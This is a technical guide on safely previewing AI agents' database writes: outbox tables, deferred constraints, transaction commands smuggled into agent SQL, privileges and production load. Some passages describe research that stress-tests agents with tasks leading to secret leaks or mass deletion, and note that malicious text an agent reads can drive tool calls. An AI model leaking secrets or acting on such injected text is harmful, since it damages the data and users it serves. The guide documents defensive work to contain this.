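The most reliable remedy is to make no outside calls in triggers at all. With an outbox, the trigger only adds a row to an ordinary table that describes the message:

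```sql
INSERT INTO email_outbox (order_id, template)
VALUES (NEW.id, 'order_delayed');
```

A separate worker program reads the table, sends the emails and marks each row as sent. In the example of the 500 orders, the preview adds 500 rows and the rollback removes them. Before the rollback, the tool server can show the reviewer that the write would send 500 emails. The preview is safe, and it is also accurate because it runs the same trigger as the approved write.

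pg_net's queue is a ready-made outbox, but it uses an unlogged table, whose contents PostgreSQL doesn't preserve after a crash. If the server crashes just after the approved write commits, the orders are marked as delayed but some customers may never hear about it. An ordinary table keeps the messages. Pigsty recommends an outbox and an external worker for deliveries that have to survive a failure.

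The worker must read only committed rows. PostgreSQL guarantees this. SQL Server has a query option called NOLOCK that returns uncommitted rows, and some developers add it to make queries faster. A worker that uses it could read the preview's 500 rows before the rollback and send the emails.

An outbox doesn't suit code that needs a reply before the transaction commits, such as a trigger that calls a fraud-checking service to decide whether to accept an order. The application should make such a call before it opens the transaction and pass the result to the database as an ordinary value.

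Moving calls out of triggers is worthwhile even without agents. Pachot points out that ordinary transactions also roll back, and that a database may run a trigger more than once for the same change, as Oracle can when it restarts an UPDATE. He recommends sending the email from a clearly named procedure instead of the trigger, with a parameter that turns sending on or off. If an agent then runs a plain UPDATE, it will only update the row.

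### Holding back an agent's own actions with Cordon

An agent may also have tools that send messages directly. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the outbox to all of an agent's tools. Its program, also called Cordon, intercepts each tool call before it takes effect.

In one of their examples, an agent investigates a service failure. It reads log files that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon handles the task as follows:

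1. It records which results the agent used to produce each later one, so it can trace the message back to the log files.
2. It applies changes to local files in a separate copy, which the agent can read but nobody else sees.
3. It places the Slack message in an outbox without sending it.
4. When the agent has finished, it checks the whole chain of steps against the rules and the agent's permissions.
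5. If the check succeeds, it keeps the file changes and releases the message. Otherwise it discards both. Some actions wait for a person's approval.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 tasks that each led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in every task, whereas Cordon stopped it every time. The researchers also imitated nine kinds of existing defence, such as checks on single tool calls and filters on outgoing text, and tried each on five of the tasks. These defences stopped 14 harmful actions in time and detected another five too late.

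The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score shows that the mechanism works on those risks, but not how often it would miss others. The tests on ordinary work are reassuring. With Cordon, the agent solved 90% of the tasks in one standard benchmark, compared with 87.5% without it, and all the tasks in another. When a person approved every risky action, the average time per task across the 45 tasks rose from about 26 to 31 seconds, including the wait for approval.

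Cordon can't hold back side effects that it can't observe, and Chen and colleagues exclude tools with such effects from its guarantees. An email sent by a database trigger is an example. Cordon would observe the tool call that contains the UPDATE, but not the database server's request to the mail service. A company that uses Cordon therefore still needs an outbox table for its triggers.

### Compensating for effects that can't be undone

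If a preview has already sent something, the remaining option is compensation, a second action taken to counteract the first. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) includes compensation in its definition of a transaction for agents, in which the system rolls back or compensates for whatever effects it can if a task fails. The paper proposes building this into an agent's tools, with a log that records each action before it happens and an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request.

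Compensation works best if the outside service offers a real reversal, such as a refund or a cancelled booking. Emails can't be reversed. The shop could send a correction to the 500 customers, but 200 of them would already have read the false news, and the other 300 would be confused by a correction to a delay that is real. The shop would also need the mail service's records to find out whom to write to, because the tool server's log contains the previewed UPDATE but not the trigger's requests.

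An idempotency key would prevent duplicate emails if the trigger built it from the order number and the new status, and the mail service ignored keys it had already received. Customers would still receive the emails sent during the preview, even if the reviewer rejected the write.

Sun and colleagues' experiments don't test compensation for outside effects. Their system scored 74.6% on 104 data-analysis tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same language model. It discarded failed steps before they could affect later ones, which is much easier when a step changes a working file than when it sends an email.

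## What happens only at commit, where a preview never arrives?

A successful preview shows that a statement ran, but the commit could still fail because databases leave some checks until COMMIT, and a preview ends in ROLLBACK instead. A preview also doesn't show any work that other programs may start when a transaction commits.

### A missing customer that the preview accepts

If an agent proposes an order for a customer who doesn't exist, an ordinary foreign key makes even the preview fail. But a developer can also declare a deferred constraint, which PostgreSQL checks at commit instead of after each statement:

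```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT orders_customer_fk
FOREIGN KEY (customer_id) REFERENCES customers (id)
DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED;
```

This is useful when related rows arrive in an awkward order, for example when an import loads orders before customers.

Suppose the `customers` table holds ids 1 and 2, and the agent proposes an order for customer 3:

| Step | Preview | Approved write |
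|---|---|---|
| INSERT | Returns one new order | Returns one new order |
| Last statement | ROLLBACK succeeds | COMMIT fails because customer 3 doesn't exist |

When the commit fails, PostgreSQL undoes the whole transaction, so the database never holds an order without a customer. But the reviewer has approved a write that could not have worked. A tool server that reports success as soon as the INSERT returns a row would mislead the agent, so the server has to wait for the reply to COMMIT. It also has to read that reply, because PostgreSQL returns "ROLLBACK" and no error if an earlier statement in the transaction has failed.

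jpka's documentation for version 0.3.1 of sw-postgres-mcp mentions no extra step for deferred constraints, so its preview would presumably accept the order for customer 3.

### Forcing the checks before the rollback

One extra line makes the preview fail as the commit would:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders (customer_id, status) VALUES (3, 'new') RETURNING *;
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
ROLLBACK;
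```

According to PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* documentation, the command retroactively checks all changes that PostgreSQL would otherwise have checked at commit, and it fails if any of them violates a constraint. The agent then receives the foreign-key error before anyone reviews the change.

The command matters only for rules that a developer has declared deferrable:

| Rule | Can PostgreSQL defer it? |
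|---|---|
| NOT NULL and CHECK | Never |
| UNIQUE and PRIMARY KEY | If declared DEFERRABLE |
| Foreign key | If declared DEFERRABLE |
| EXCLUDE, which can forbid overlapping bookings | If declared DEFERRABLE |
| Constraint trigger | If declared DEFERRABLE |

The server should send the line at the end of the preview. If it sent the line first, PostgreSQL would check the rules after every statement, and a preview that inserted an order before its customer would fail even though the commit would have succeeded.

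The server should also fetch the affected rows before it sends the line, because PostgreSQL rejects further queries after an error. To avoid this restriction, the server can set a savepoint, check a single constraint by name, roll back to the savepoint if the check fails, and go on to the next constraint. The agent then learns about all the broken constraints at once, although PostgreSQL still reports only the first bad row for each.

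Outside a transaction block, SET CONSTRAINTS only produces a warning. A server that sent the command over the wrong pooled connection would therefore check nothing, so it should treat the warning as a failed preview.

An administrator can find out whether a database has any such rules:

```sql
SELECT conrelid::regclass AS table_name, conname, contype, condeferred
FROM pg_constraint WHERE condeferrable;
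```

The last column shows whether PostgreSQL defers the constraint by default. Constraints are not deferrable unless they are declared that way, so in many databases this query returns no rows.

### Deferred triggers

A constraint trigger enforces a rule too complicated for an ordinary constraint. In a bookkeeping database, for example, the credits and debits of each payment must add up to zero. The first of two entries breaks this rule until the second is added, so the developer defers the trigger until the end of the transaction. If an agent proposes only one of the entries, a simple preview succeeds but the commit fails. The preview can catch the missing entry by using SET CONSTRAINTS to run the trigger before rolling back.

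According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE TRIGGER*, if a trigger has a WHEN condition that determines whether it runs, the server evaluates that condition immediately after changing the row, even if the trigger itself is deferred. PostgreSQL also never defers the deletions of a foreign-key cascade, so the 320 orders that disappear with the eight test customers are already gone when the server reads the statistics, with or without SET CONSTRAINTS.

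Forcing a deferred trigger runs all of its code, which can do harm. Suppose a deferred trigger uses pgsql-http to email a customer. A preview that goes straight to ROLLBACK never runs the trigger, so it sends no email, but running SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE first would send it. On a database with such triggers, the server should name the constraints to check instead of using ALL. In the query above, triggers have the type `t`. If two tables in the same schema use the same constraint name, the command applies to both.

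A deferred trigger can also write rows, for example to a summary table. The server should read the statistics view again after SET CONSTRAINTS, because the first reading can't include those rows.

### Conflicts with other transactions

SET CONSTRAINTS works because a deferred constraint depends on data available to the preview. Other commits fail because of what another session did at the same time, which an earlier preview can't show.

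Under PostgreSQL's Serializable level, the result of several simultaneous transactions must match the result of running them one at a time. If PostgreSQL can't guarantee this, it cancels one of them. PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI* gives the example of a bank that lets customers withdraw up to the total of all their accounts. Kevin has $500 in savings and $500 in checking. Suppose an agent's preview of a $900 withdrawal from checking has succeeded and a person has approved it:

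1. The server begins the approved transaction and reads a total of $1,000, so the withdrawal is allowed.
2. Another session reads the same total and withdraws $900 from savings.
3. The server withdraws $900 from checking. Neither session has changed a row that the other changed, so neither has to wait.
4. The other session commits.
5. The server sends COMMIT, and PostgreSQL returns an error.

When the server retries, it reads a total of $100 and rejects the withdrawal. Under Repeatable Read, both commits could have succeeded, and Kevin would have taken $1,800 from accounts holding $1,000.

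This error occurs only under Serializable, according to pganalyze's *U139*, so a tool server that uses the default Read Committed level gets neither the error nor Serializable's protection.

A serialization failure (error code 40001) can also occur before COMMIT. In *SSI retry strategy*, Hermant quotes PostgreSQL developer Kevin Grittner's advice to expect one on any statement except ROLLBACK. A preview can therefore fail this way too, and the server should then rerun it, because the agent's SQL may be correct.

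Retrying an approved write is harder. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* tells programmers to repeat the complete transaction, including the logic that decides which SQL to send. With an agent, that logic includes the model's choice of statement and the person's approval. If the agent chose $900 because it had read a total of $1,000, resending the same statement skips the choice that needs to be repeated. It would be safer for the server to start again with a new preview.

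PostgreSQL can also do most of a commit and then cancel it. PREPARE TRANSACTION, the first half of a two-phase commit, runs the deferred checks and checks for serialization conflicts, and ROLLBACK PREPARED then discards the transaction. But the conflict check only rules out conflicts with transactions that overlapped with the preview. The feature is off by default, and if the server crashes between the two commands, the prepared transaction keeps its locks even after the database restarts. SET CONSTRAINTS is better for most previews.

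### Clusters, distributed databases and materialized views

Galera, which replicates MySQL and MariaDB databases across several servers, can cause similar conflicts without any special isolation level. Each server runs a transaction using only its own row locks. At COMMIT, it sends the changes to the others, and a step called certification checks whether another server has just changed the same rows. If so, the commit fails, usually with an error that mentions a deadlock. MySQL's Group Replication has the same step, but conflicts arise only if several servers accept writes, and by default only one does.

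Suppose an agent changes a lamp's price on server A while a customer's purchase reduces the lamp's stock on server B. On a single server, one UPDATE would wait for the other. In the cluster, both run immediately and one fails at commit. A team can avoid most of these failures by sending all writes to the same server.

Some distributed databases also check for conflicts late. Aurora DSQL uses optimistic concurrency control, so transactions run without locking rows and the database checks for conflicts at commit. CockroachDB can return a retry error under Serializable, its default isolation level. Cockroach Labs' *transaction retry error reference* says the message begins with "restart transaction" and programs that send their statements individually should be able to retry. This advice applies to a tool server that runs an approved write in steps.

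Oracle can refresh a materialized view, a stored query result, as part of each commit. Developers sometimes put a constraint on such a view to enforce a rule that covers many rows. If the refreshed result breaks the rule, the commit fails. The server shouldn't refresh the view inside a preview, because Oracle's refresh procedure commits the transaction. Instead, the server can run the view's query as an ordinary SELECT and check the result against the rule.

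| Cause of a failed commit | What a preview can do |
|---|---|
| Deferred constraint or trigger in PostgreSQL | Force the check with SET CONSTRAINTS |
| Rule on an Oracle materialized view | Run the view's query and test the rule |
| Serialization conflict | Nothing reliable, because it depends on other transactions |
| Certification in Galera or Group Replication | Nothing reliable, for the same reason |
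| Conflict in Aurora DSQL or CockroachDB | Nothing reliable, for the same reason |

The connection can also break after the server sends COMMIT but before the database replies. The database may or may not have kept the write, so a blind retry could raise every price twice. To avoid this, the server can insert the plan token into a table as part of the approved transaction, then look for it after reconnecting. The token is there only if the write was committed.

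### NOTIFY messages

Programs connected to a PostgreSQL database can signal each other with NOTIFY. A program that runs LISTEN with a channel's name receives every message that other sessions send to that channel. A trigger on `orders` might send the id of each changed order so that a website can update the right pages.

jpka's documentation for version 0.3.1 is wrong about these messages. Its list of limitations warns that if a trigger fires a NOTIFY during a preview, that effect "already happened" and the rollback can't undo it. The same sentence covers triggers that call an outside service, and for many of those the warning is correct. But PostgreSQL's *NOTIFY* explains that the database delivers the messages only if the transaction commits. Comments in the source file PostgreSQL's *async.c* describe the mechanism: the session keeps its messages in a private list and moves them to a shared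 queue just before the commit. A rollback discards the list.

The mistake is a cautious one, but an operator who believed it might ban previews on tables where they are harmless. The real limitation is that the preview doesn't show what the listening programs will do. It can't list the messages either, because PostgreSQL has no query for reading a session's private list of pending messages. With pg_net, by contrast, the server can read the waiting requests before it rolls back the transaction.

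The number of messages can also differ from the number of rows. PostgreSQL merges identical messages within one transaction, so a trigger that sends only "changed" for each of 500 orders produces one message, while a trigger that sends each order's id produces 500. PostgreSQL never merges messages from different transactions, so if an agent commits the approved change in five batches, the listeners receive "changed" five times.

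NOTIFY can make a commit fail if the shared queue is full. A preview can't reveal this, because PostgreSQL adds messages to the queue only at commit. A preview does catch a message that is too long, because PostgreSQL checks the length immediately. The queue holds 8 GB in a standard installation, so it rarely fills. The usual cause would be a listening program that leaves a transaction open for a very long time, which prevents PostgreSQL from clearing old messages. The function `pg_notification_queue_usage()` returns the fraction of the queue in use, and a tool server can check it before an important write.

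A preview can also run faster than the real write. When a transaction that has used NOTIFY commits, it takes a lock that makes other such transactions wait until it has finished. A preview never takes this lock. *Postgres LISTEN/NOTIFY Can Actually Scale*, from DBOS, a company that sells workflow software, measured the effect with a trigger that sent a message for every new row. Even a large database could not sustain more than 2,900 writes per second, although neither its processor nor its disk was busy. After the developers collected messages in memory and sent them in batches, it reached 60,000. An agent that commits thousands of small writes could run into this limit even if each preview took a millisecond.

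*postgres listen notify does not scale*, a post on Recall.ai's website, attributes major downtime in March 2025 to the lock and says that PostgreSQL has since fixed the problem. DBOS disagrees that it has been fixed, and the release notes support its view. They list an improvement in version 19 that wakes only the sessions listening for a given message, but they don't list the removal of the lock (PostgreSQL, 2026).

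### Programs that react to committed changes

Change data capture copies changes from the database's log to other systems, which might then recalculate a sales report or reserve stock in a warehouse. These systems don't act on a preview's changes because the transaction never commits. PostgreSQL can start sending a very large transaction's changes before it ends, but the receiving program has to discard them if the transaction rolls back.

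Suppose the shop's warehouse program releases the reserved stock of every delayed order so that other customers can buy it. The preview of the change to 500 orders shows 500 rows with a new status, but not that the program will release 500 reservations within seconds of the commit. The warehouse doesn't appear anywhere in the agent's SQL or the table's triggers.

An outbox table narrows this gap, because the preview can list the messages to be sent. But it can't show what happens when the worker program delivers them. The mail service might reject 12 of the 500 addresses, or block the shop for sending too much mail at once.

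A tool server can at least warn the reviewer that other systems receive changes to a table. In PostgreSQL, many of these programs rely on a publication, a named list of tables whose changes they can read:

```sql
SELECT pubname FROM pg_publication_tables
WHERE schemaname = 'public' AND tablename = 'orders';
```

The result contains only the publications' names, so somebody has to keep a record of which programs use each publication and what those programs do. The record also has to include programs that read the log without a publication and programs that query the table every few minutes.

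The reviewer needs this information before approving the write because a later correction may not undo all of its effects. A second UPDATE can restore the 500 orders to their old status, and the warehouse program will receive that change too, but by then it may have sold the stock to somebody else.

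## Can the submitted SQL end the preview transaction itself?

It can, if the tool server passes on whatever SQL the agent writes. The server starts a preview with BEGIN, ends it with ROLLBACK, and sends the agent's SQL over the same connection. The database handles a command the same way whether the server or the agent wrote it. A COMMIT in the agent's SQL therefore makes the previewed write permanent, and everything after it runs outside the preview.

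An agent can cause this by accident, because a conventional SQL script contains its own transaction. Suppose an agent wants to close the expired trials and writes the script as a careful developer would:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed' WHERE trial_ends < DATE '2026-12-01';
COMMIT;
```

The tool server sends its own BEGIN before the script and its own ROLLBACK afterward, so the database receives five commands:

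| Command | Sender | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Tool server | Opens the preview transaction | Opens the preview transaction |
| BEGIN | Agent | Only gives a warning | Commits the preview transaction and opens another |
| UPDATE | Agent | Closes three accounts | Closes three accounts |
| COMMIT | Agent | Makes the UPDATE permanent | Makes the UPDATE permanent |
| ROLLBACK | Tool server | Cancels nothing | Cancels nothing |

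Two paying customers have lost their accounts, but the preview can look normal because the UPDATE reported three rows as usual.

PostgreSQL developers ran into this problem in February 2006, when Riggs and Lane, in *pgsql*, discussed a new option that wraps a whole script in one transaction. The option failed on backup-restore scripts because they already contained BEGIN and COMMIT. Lane agreed that the inner commands were unnecessary. Years later, *PSQL(1)*, the PostgreSQL 11 manual page for the command-line program psql, still warned that the option doesn't work as intended if the script contains such commands.

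### A second BEGIN in MySQL

In PostgreSQL, a BEGIN inside an open transaction leaves the transaction as it was, according to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN(7)* (2025). MySQL doesn't nest transactions, so it commits the open one before starting another. A script can therefore break a MySQL preview even if it contains no COMMIT. If the script raises some prices, sends START TRANSACTION and then takes some products off sale, the server's ROLLBACK undoes both changes in PostgreSQL but only the second in MySQL.

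In MySQL, `SET autocommit = 1` also commits the open transaction if autocommit was off. It can therefore commit a preview's writes when the tool server started the preview by turning autocommit off. Schema changes also commit the open transaction, as described earlier.

### Statements that follow a COMMIT

Stacked statements are several SQL statements sent to the database as one text. According to *Message Flow* in the PostgreSQL 19 manual, the database runs them as a single transaction unless the text contains transaction commands. After a COMMIT or ROLLBACK, it runs the remaining statements in a new transaction and commits it at the end of the text if there was no error. A ROLLBACK in the agent's text is therefore dangerous too, because any later writes become permanent.

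Errors make the outcome harder to predict. In one of the manual's examples, the text inserts a row and commits, then inserts a second row and divides by zero. The error undoes the second INSERT but not the first. If the last statement had a misspelled keyword instead, PostgreSQL would run none of the text, because it checks the syntax of the whole text first. If it had a misspelled table name, the earlier statements would still run, because PostgreSQL detects that kind of error only later.

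If a tool server sends its own commands and the agent's SQL as one message, PostgreSQL stops at the first error and never reaches the ROLLBACK at the end. The connection then stays in a failed transaction, and the next preview on it also fails. The server should send ROLLBACK as a separate message, whether or not the statement succeeded.

### Sending one statement per message

Read-only modes in several agent database servers failed because they relied on incomplete checks of the SQL text, according to security notices from OSV (*GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw*, 2025) and AWS (*CVE-2026-85787* and *CVE-2026-85788*, both 2026). A preview that relies on such checks has the same weakness, so the database should enforce its defences wherever possible.

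One of these is a protocol that accepts only one statement per message, such as PostgreSQL's extended protocol, which carries parameters separately from the SQL. If a message contains more than one statement, PostgreSQL returns a syntax error and runs none of them. PostgreSQL's simple protocol allows any number of statements in a message.

A developer may choose between the two protocols without realizing it. In PostgreSQL's C library, `PQexec` accepts stacked statements and `PQexecParams` accepts only one, according to *Command Execution Functions* in Crunchy Data's copy of the manual. Other client libraries have their own rules, so the developer should test by sending two harmless SELECT statements in one string and checking that the database rejects them.

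MySQL is stricter by default. According to MySQL's *Multiple Statement Execution Support*, its C library treats each submitted string as one statement unless the program turns on the option for multiple statements, and prepared statements never accept more than one. A tool server for MySQL should leave that option off.

The extended protocol guarantees that nothing can follow the agent's statement in the same message, but COMMIT alone is a valid single statement, so the server still has to refuse it. The documentation for one PostgreSQL server listed on Glama is unusually clear about these limits. It describes the extended protocol as a guarantee against stacked statements only, and the server's keyword search as a quick way to give the agent a helpful error, not as a guarantee.

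Some tasks need several related writes in one preview. The agent can send these as a list, and the server can run them one at a time in the same transaction after checking each one.

### Refusing transaction commands

According to Glama, Brandon Ta's guard for SQLite accepts a single write statement and refuses BEGIN and COMMIT from the agent, so that only the guard controls the transaction. A preview tool has no reason to accept these commands. It should return an error with an instruction to send the UPDATE without them, because otherwise the agent may keep rewriting the same script.

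The allowlist that keeps schema changes out of a MySQL preview also blocks transaction commands, because it permits only a few kinds of statement. It relies on a parser, which turns SQL into a tree showing the kind of statement and what each part does. One server on Glama parses every statement with the pglast library and rejects any that its policy doesn't allow. MCPg, a server on the package site PyPI, also checks each statement's tree against an allowlist.

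A parser-based allowlist guarantees that only the listed kinds of statement reach the database if the parser reads the text exactly as the database does, so the parser has to match the database product and version. The parse tree also doesn't show what a function called by an allowed statement does. The developer of the pglast server says the policy protects against ordinary mistakes but doesn't replace database roles. Ta writes about checks that search for text patterns: "Anything a regex decides, a determined input can undecide." Ta's guard uses a text check only to label log entries and error messages.

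On MySQL, running the preview in an XA transaction blocks BEGIN, START TRANSACTION and schema changes. The tool server must then also refuse XA commands from the agent.

### Structured arguments instead of SQL

A tool server can avoid most of this by not accepting SQL at all. The agent could propose closing the expired trials like this:

```json
{
  "table": "accounts",
  "set": { "status": "closed" },
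  "where": [
    { "column": "trial_ends", "operator": "<", "value": "2026-12-01" }
  ]
}
```

The server checks the table and column names against the schema and the operator against a fixed list. It then writes the UPDATE itself and sends the values as parameters. If the agent put the word COMMIT in a value, the database would treat it as ordinary text. The agent therefore can't send a transaction command, as long as no argument is itself SQL. A tool that takes the whole WHERE condition as free text still needs the other defences.

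Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a server that builds the SQL from the agent's request, and lists its seven tools, including `create_record`, `update_record` and `delete_record`. Microsoft chose this design mainly for accuracy, since models are most likely to make subtle errors in complex queries. One of the tools, `execute_entity`, runs stored procedures, which can contain their own transaction commands. An operator who adds previews to such a server should switch this tool off or read the procedures first. Operators can turn each tool on or off separately.

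The simple format above is less flexible than SQL. It can't express, for example, an UPDATE that takes its new values from another table, and each extension gives the server's developer more code to get right.

### Checking that the transaction is still the same one

Before reporting a preview, the server should check that the transaction it opened is still open. PostgreSQL reports to the client after each message whether a transaction is open, but not whether it is the same one. A script could commit the original transaction and leave a second one open, and the status would still look correct.

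In PostgreSQL, the server can compare the times at which the transaction began:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT transaction_timestamp();
-- the agent's statement runs here
SELECT transaction_timestamp();
ROLLBACK;
```

The two timestamps are identical if the transaction is still the same one, and the second is later if the agent's SQL ended it. The server has to send its BEGIN in a separate message from that SQL, because two transactions started in the same message can have the same timestamp.

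If the statement fails, PostgreSQL rejects the second SELECT, and the server can't compare the times. If the text contained several statements, an earlier one might already have committed. That can't happen when each message is limited to one statement and transaction commands are blocked, so the check works best together with the other defences.

The check detects a broken preview but doesn't prevent one. If the times differ, the server should issue no plan token, report that the write may be permanent, and stop further previews until a person has looked at the data. Otherwise an approved write could take effect twice.

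### Why database privileges don't depend on the text

All the checks on the text rely on the tool server to predict what the database will do with it. Privileges avoid this weakness because the database checks them when it runs each statement, whether the statement is inside the preview, after a COMMIT or in a form that the parser misread. If the role has no permission to delete customers, the deletion fails in all three cases.

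AWS calls a role with minimal privileges the strongest control for its PostgreSQL tool server, because the database enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. For reading, AWS advises giving the role only permission to connect and run SELECT on the schemas the agent needs, and making every transaction read-only. For writing, it advises granting only the INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE privileges required, on the necessary tables. It says the server should not connect as a superuser in either case. In its notice about the MySQL server, AWS describes the read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions as the effective boundary.

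Cockroach Labs gives similar guidance for CockroachDB's tool server. The server's settings determine which tools the agent can use, but the SQL user can do only what its privileges allow. The company adds that the server can't distinguish a call the user intended from one caused by malicious text the agent has read. Cockroach Labs suggests, for example, granting the SQL user SELECT, INSERT and UPDATE but not DELETE.

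PostgreSQL can limit a role to single columns. For an agent that only opens and closes accounts, an administrator could use:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON accounts TO preview_writer;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON accounts TO preview_writer;
```

If this role has no other privileges on the table, it can't delete an account or change its plan, however the agent writes the SQL.

### Why a read-only role can't protect a write preview

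A preview runs the real write, so the database role it uses needs write permission. With a read-only role, like the one jpka's server uses for queries, the UPDATE would fail and the reviewer would learn nothing about its effect. The read-only sessions described in Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* don't help either, because no new transaction in them can change data.

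PostgreSQL and MySQL also have no privilege that allows an UPDATE but forbids a COMMIT. If the agent's SQL ends the preview transaction, the role's privileges permit the write that the reviewer was supposed to judge. The role `preview_writer` could not delete the three accounts, but it could permanently close them. The earlier defences have to prevent this failure, because privileges only limit the damage it can do.

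Read-only mode can still catch some accidents in PostgreSQL if the server makes it the default and then opens the preview as an exception:

```sql
SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
BEGIN READ WRITE;
```

If the agent's script contains a COMMIT, the writes before it become permanent, but an ordinary write after it fails because the next transaction is read-only. The agent could change the read-only setting back, so this is only a backup safeguard. The server also has to use BEGIN READ WRITE for approved writes on the same connection.

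For a few common tasks, a developer can remove the preview role's write permission. In PostgreSQL, a `SECURITY DEFINER` function can close the accounts with its owner's permissions, save the row count in a variable, and then raise and catch an error. PostgreSQL undoes the change when the function catches the error, but the variable keeps its value, so the function can return the count. The preview role needs permission to run this function but not to change the table, and a stray `COMMIT` can't make the closures permanent because they have already been undone. The developer has to write one function for each kind of change, and none of them may run SQL supplied by the agent.

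## What load does a preview put on a production database?

A preview makes the database do nearly all the work of the real write and then discard the result. If the change is approved, the database does that work again. The load is negligible for a change to three accounts. For a million accounts, a preview can make customers wait and add hundreds of megabytes to a table, and MySQL may take longer to undo the change than it took to make it.

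The upper row limit on jpka's server doesn't prevent this, because the server refuses a write only after PostgreSQL has run it and counted the rows.

### How long other writers wait

Suppose a company wants to move a million customers from its old "starter" plan to its "basic" plan, and the UPDATE takes 20 seconds in PostgreSQL. One of these customers, number 17, changes their email address during the preview.

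| Time | Preview | Customer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts the UPDATE and soon locks row 17 | |
| 5 s | Still updating other rows | Saves a new email address, and the website's UPDATE waits |
| 6 s | Still updating other rows | Opens the account page in another tab, which loads normally |
| 20 s | Reads the results and rolls back | The new address is saved after a 15-second wait |

The account page loads because PostgreSQL's row locks don't block readers. In SQL Server, the page would have to wait too, unless the database had the `READ_COMMITTED_SNAPSHOT` option on, which is off by default.

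How much a preview blocks other transactions also depends on the kind of write. When a customer places an order, PostgreSQL checks the foreign key by taking a weak lock on the customer's row. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, this lock is compatible with an UPDATE that leaves the key columns alone, but not with a DELETE. Customers can keep ordering while a preview changes their plan, but if the preview deletes their rows, their orders wait until the rollback.

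At MySQL's default isolation level, InnoDB locks every row a statement reads while searching for matches, including rows the statement doesn't change. If the `accounts` table has no index on `trial_ends`, a preview that closes three expired trials can lock the entire table.

Two transactions can also block each other. Suppose the preview has changed account 1 and needs account 2, while a customer's transfer has changed account 2 and needs account 1. PostgreSQL detects this deadlock and cancels one transaction, but nobody can reliably predict which. It may cancel the customer's transfer and continue a preview whose changes will be discarded anyway.

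### Queries that queue behind a schema change

A schema change can stop readers as well. Many forms of ALTER TABLE need PostgreSQL's strongest table lock, the only one that blocks an ordinary SELECT. The trouble can begin before the preview even gets this lock:

| Time | Session | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Monthly report | Reads `orders` and leaves its transaction open |
| 12:00:05 | Preview | Sends an ALTER TABLE, which waits for the report |
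| 12:00:06 | Website | Sends a SELECT on `orders`, which waits behind the ALTER TABLE |
| 12:10:00 | Monthly report | Ends its transaction, and the preview gets the lock |

The website and the report could have read the table at the same time, but PostgreSQL queues the website's query behind the waiting ALTER TABLE, along with every later query on `orders`. The shop is down for ten minutes because of a preview that hasn't changed anything yet. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series of articles on PostgreSQL's settings, calls this the classic outage and attributes it to the forgotten transaction, not the schema change. An operator checking the list of sessions may see almost nothing running.

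The preview holds the lock until the rollback. Adding a column usually takes milliseconds, but adding a unique constraint to a large table can take minutes because PostgreSQL has to build an index, and no other session can read the table in the meantime. An ordinary CREATE INDEX takes a weaker lock that lets other sessions read but not write.

### Holding the transaction open for a ten-minute review

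Suppose the tool server leaves the preview of the million customers open while a manager looks at the result for ten minutes.

| | Rollback before the review | Rollback after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Time the preview locks the rows | About 20 seconds | Up to 620 seconds |
| Longest wait for a customer's change | About 20 seconds | About 620 seconds |
| Time an ALTER TABLE may have to wait | About 20 seconds | About 620 seconds, with later queries behind it |

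A long preview can make the whole website unavailable. Each time a customer tries to change a locked account, the attempt occupies a database connection until the rollback. If the website has 20 connections and customers make three such attempts a minute, no connections are left after about seven minutes, and even pages that only read data stop loading.

A small preview is also risky if it stays open. An UPDATE of three accounts locks only three rows, but it also takes a weak lock on the table that conflicts with ALTER TABLE. If a colleague deploys a schema change to `accounts` during the review, the change will wait for the preview to end, and every later query on that table will queue behind the change. PostgreSQL's manual warns against keeping transactions open for long periods, such as while waiting for user input.

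An approved write locks the rows twice, once in the preview and once when it is committed, for about 20 seconds each time. If 20 seconds is too long for customers to wait, the approved write will be a problem too, and the team should split it up or run it at night.

### How much space a preview uses in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL stores the new version of an updated row in much the same way as a new row, according to *MVCC and VACUUM* (2017). A previewed UPDATE therefore adds a full copy of every row it changes. After the rollback, these copies are dead, meaning that no transaction needs them.

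The extra space is easy to estimate. *Every UPDATE Leaves a Ghost* (Nidzwetzki, Berube and Darwich) explains that PostgreSQL stores rows in pages of 8,192 bytes, with a pointer to each row at the start of the page. If a row takes 200 bytes, including its header, and its pointer takes 4, each page has room for 40 rows after a small page header. A million rows then fill 25,000 pages, or about 205 MB.

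| Moment | Live rows | Dead versions | Table size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the preview | 1 million | 0 | 205 MB |
| After the rollback | 1 million | 1 million | 410 MB |
| After the approved write, with a cleanup in between | 1 million | 1 million | 410 MB |
| After the approved write, without a cleanup | 1 million | 2 million | 615 MB |

If the agent needs five previews in quick succession to get the condition right, the table can grow to more than 1.2 GB before anyone approves a write. Indexes grow too, by roughly 20 MB per preview for an index on a `bigint` column. PostgreSQL also sends these changes to its physical replicas, so their files grow by the same amount.

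A previewed INSERT leaves its new rows behind as dead versions. A previewed DELETE adds none because PostgreSQL only marks the existing rows, but it still has to write to every page that contains a marked row.

VACUUM can remove the preview's dead row versions as soon as the preview has ended. This frees their space for new rows but usually leaves the file at its larger size. The cleanup also causes a lot of disk traffic, according to PostgreSQL's documentation. VACUUM FULL shrinks the file but blocks reads while it runs. In PostgreSQL 19, the new command `REPACK (CONCURRENTLY)` can shrink a table without blocking reads or writes.

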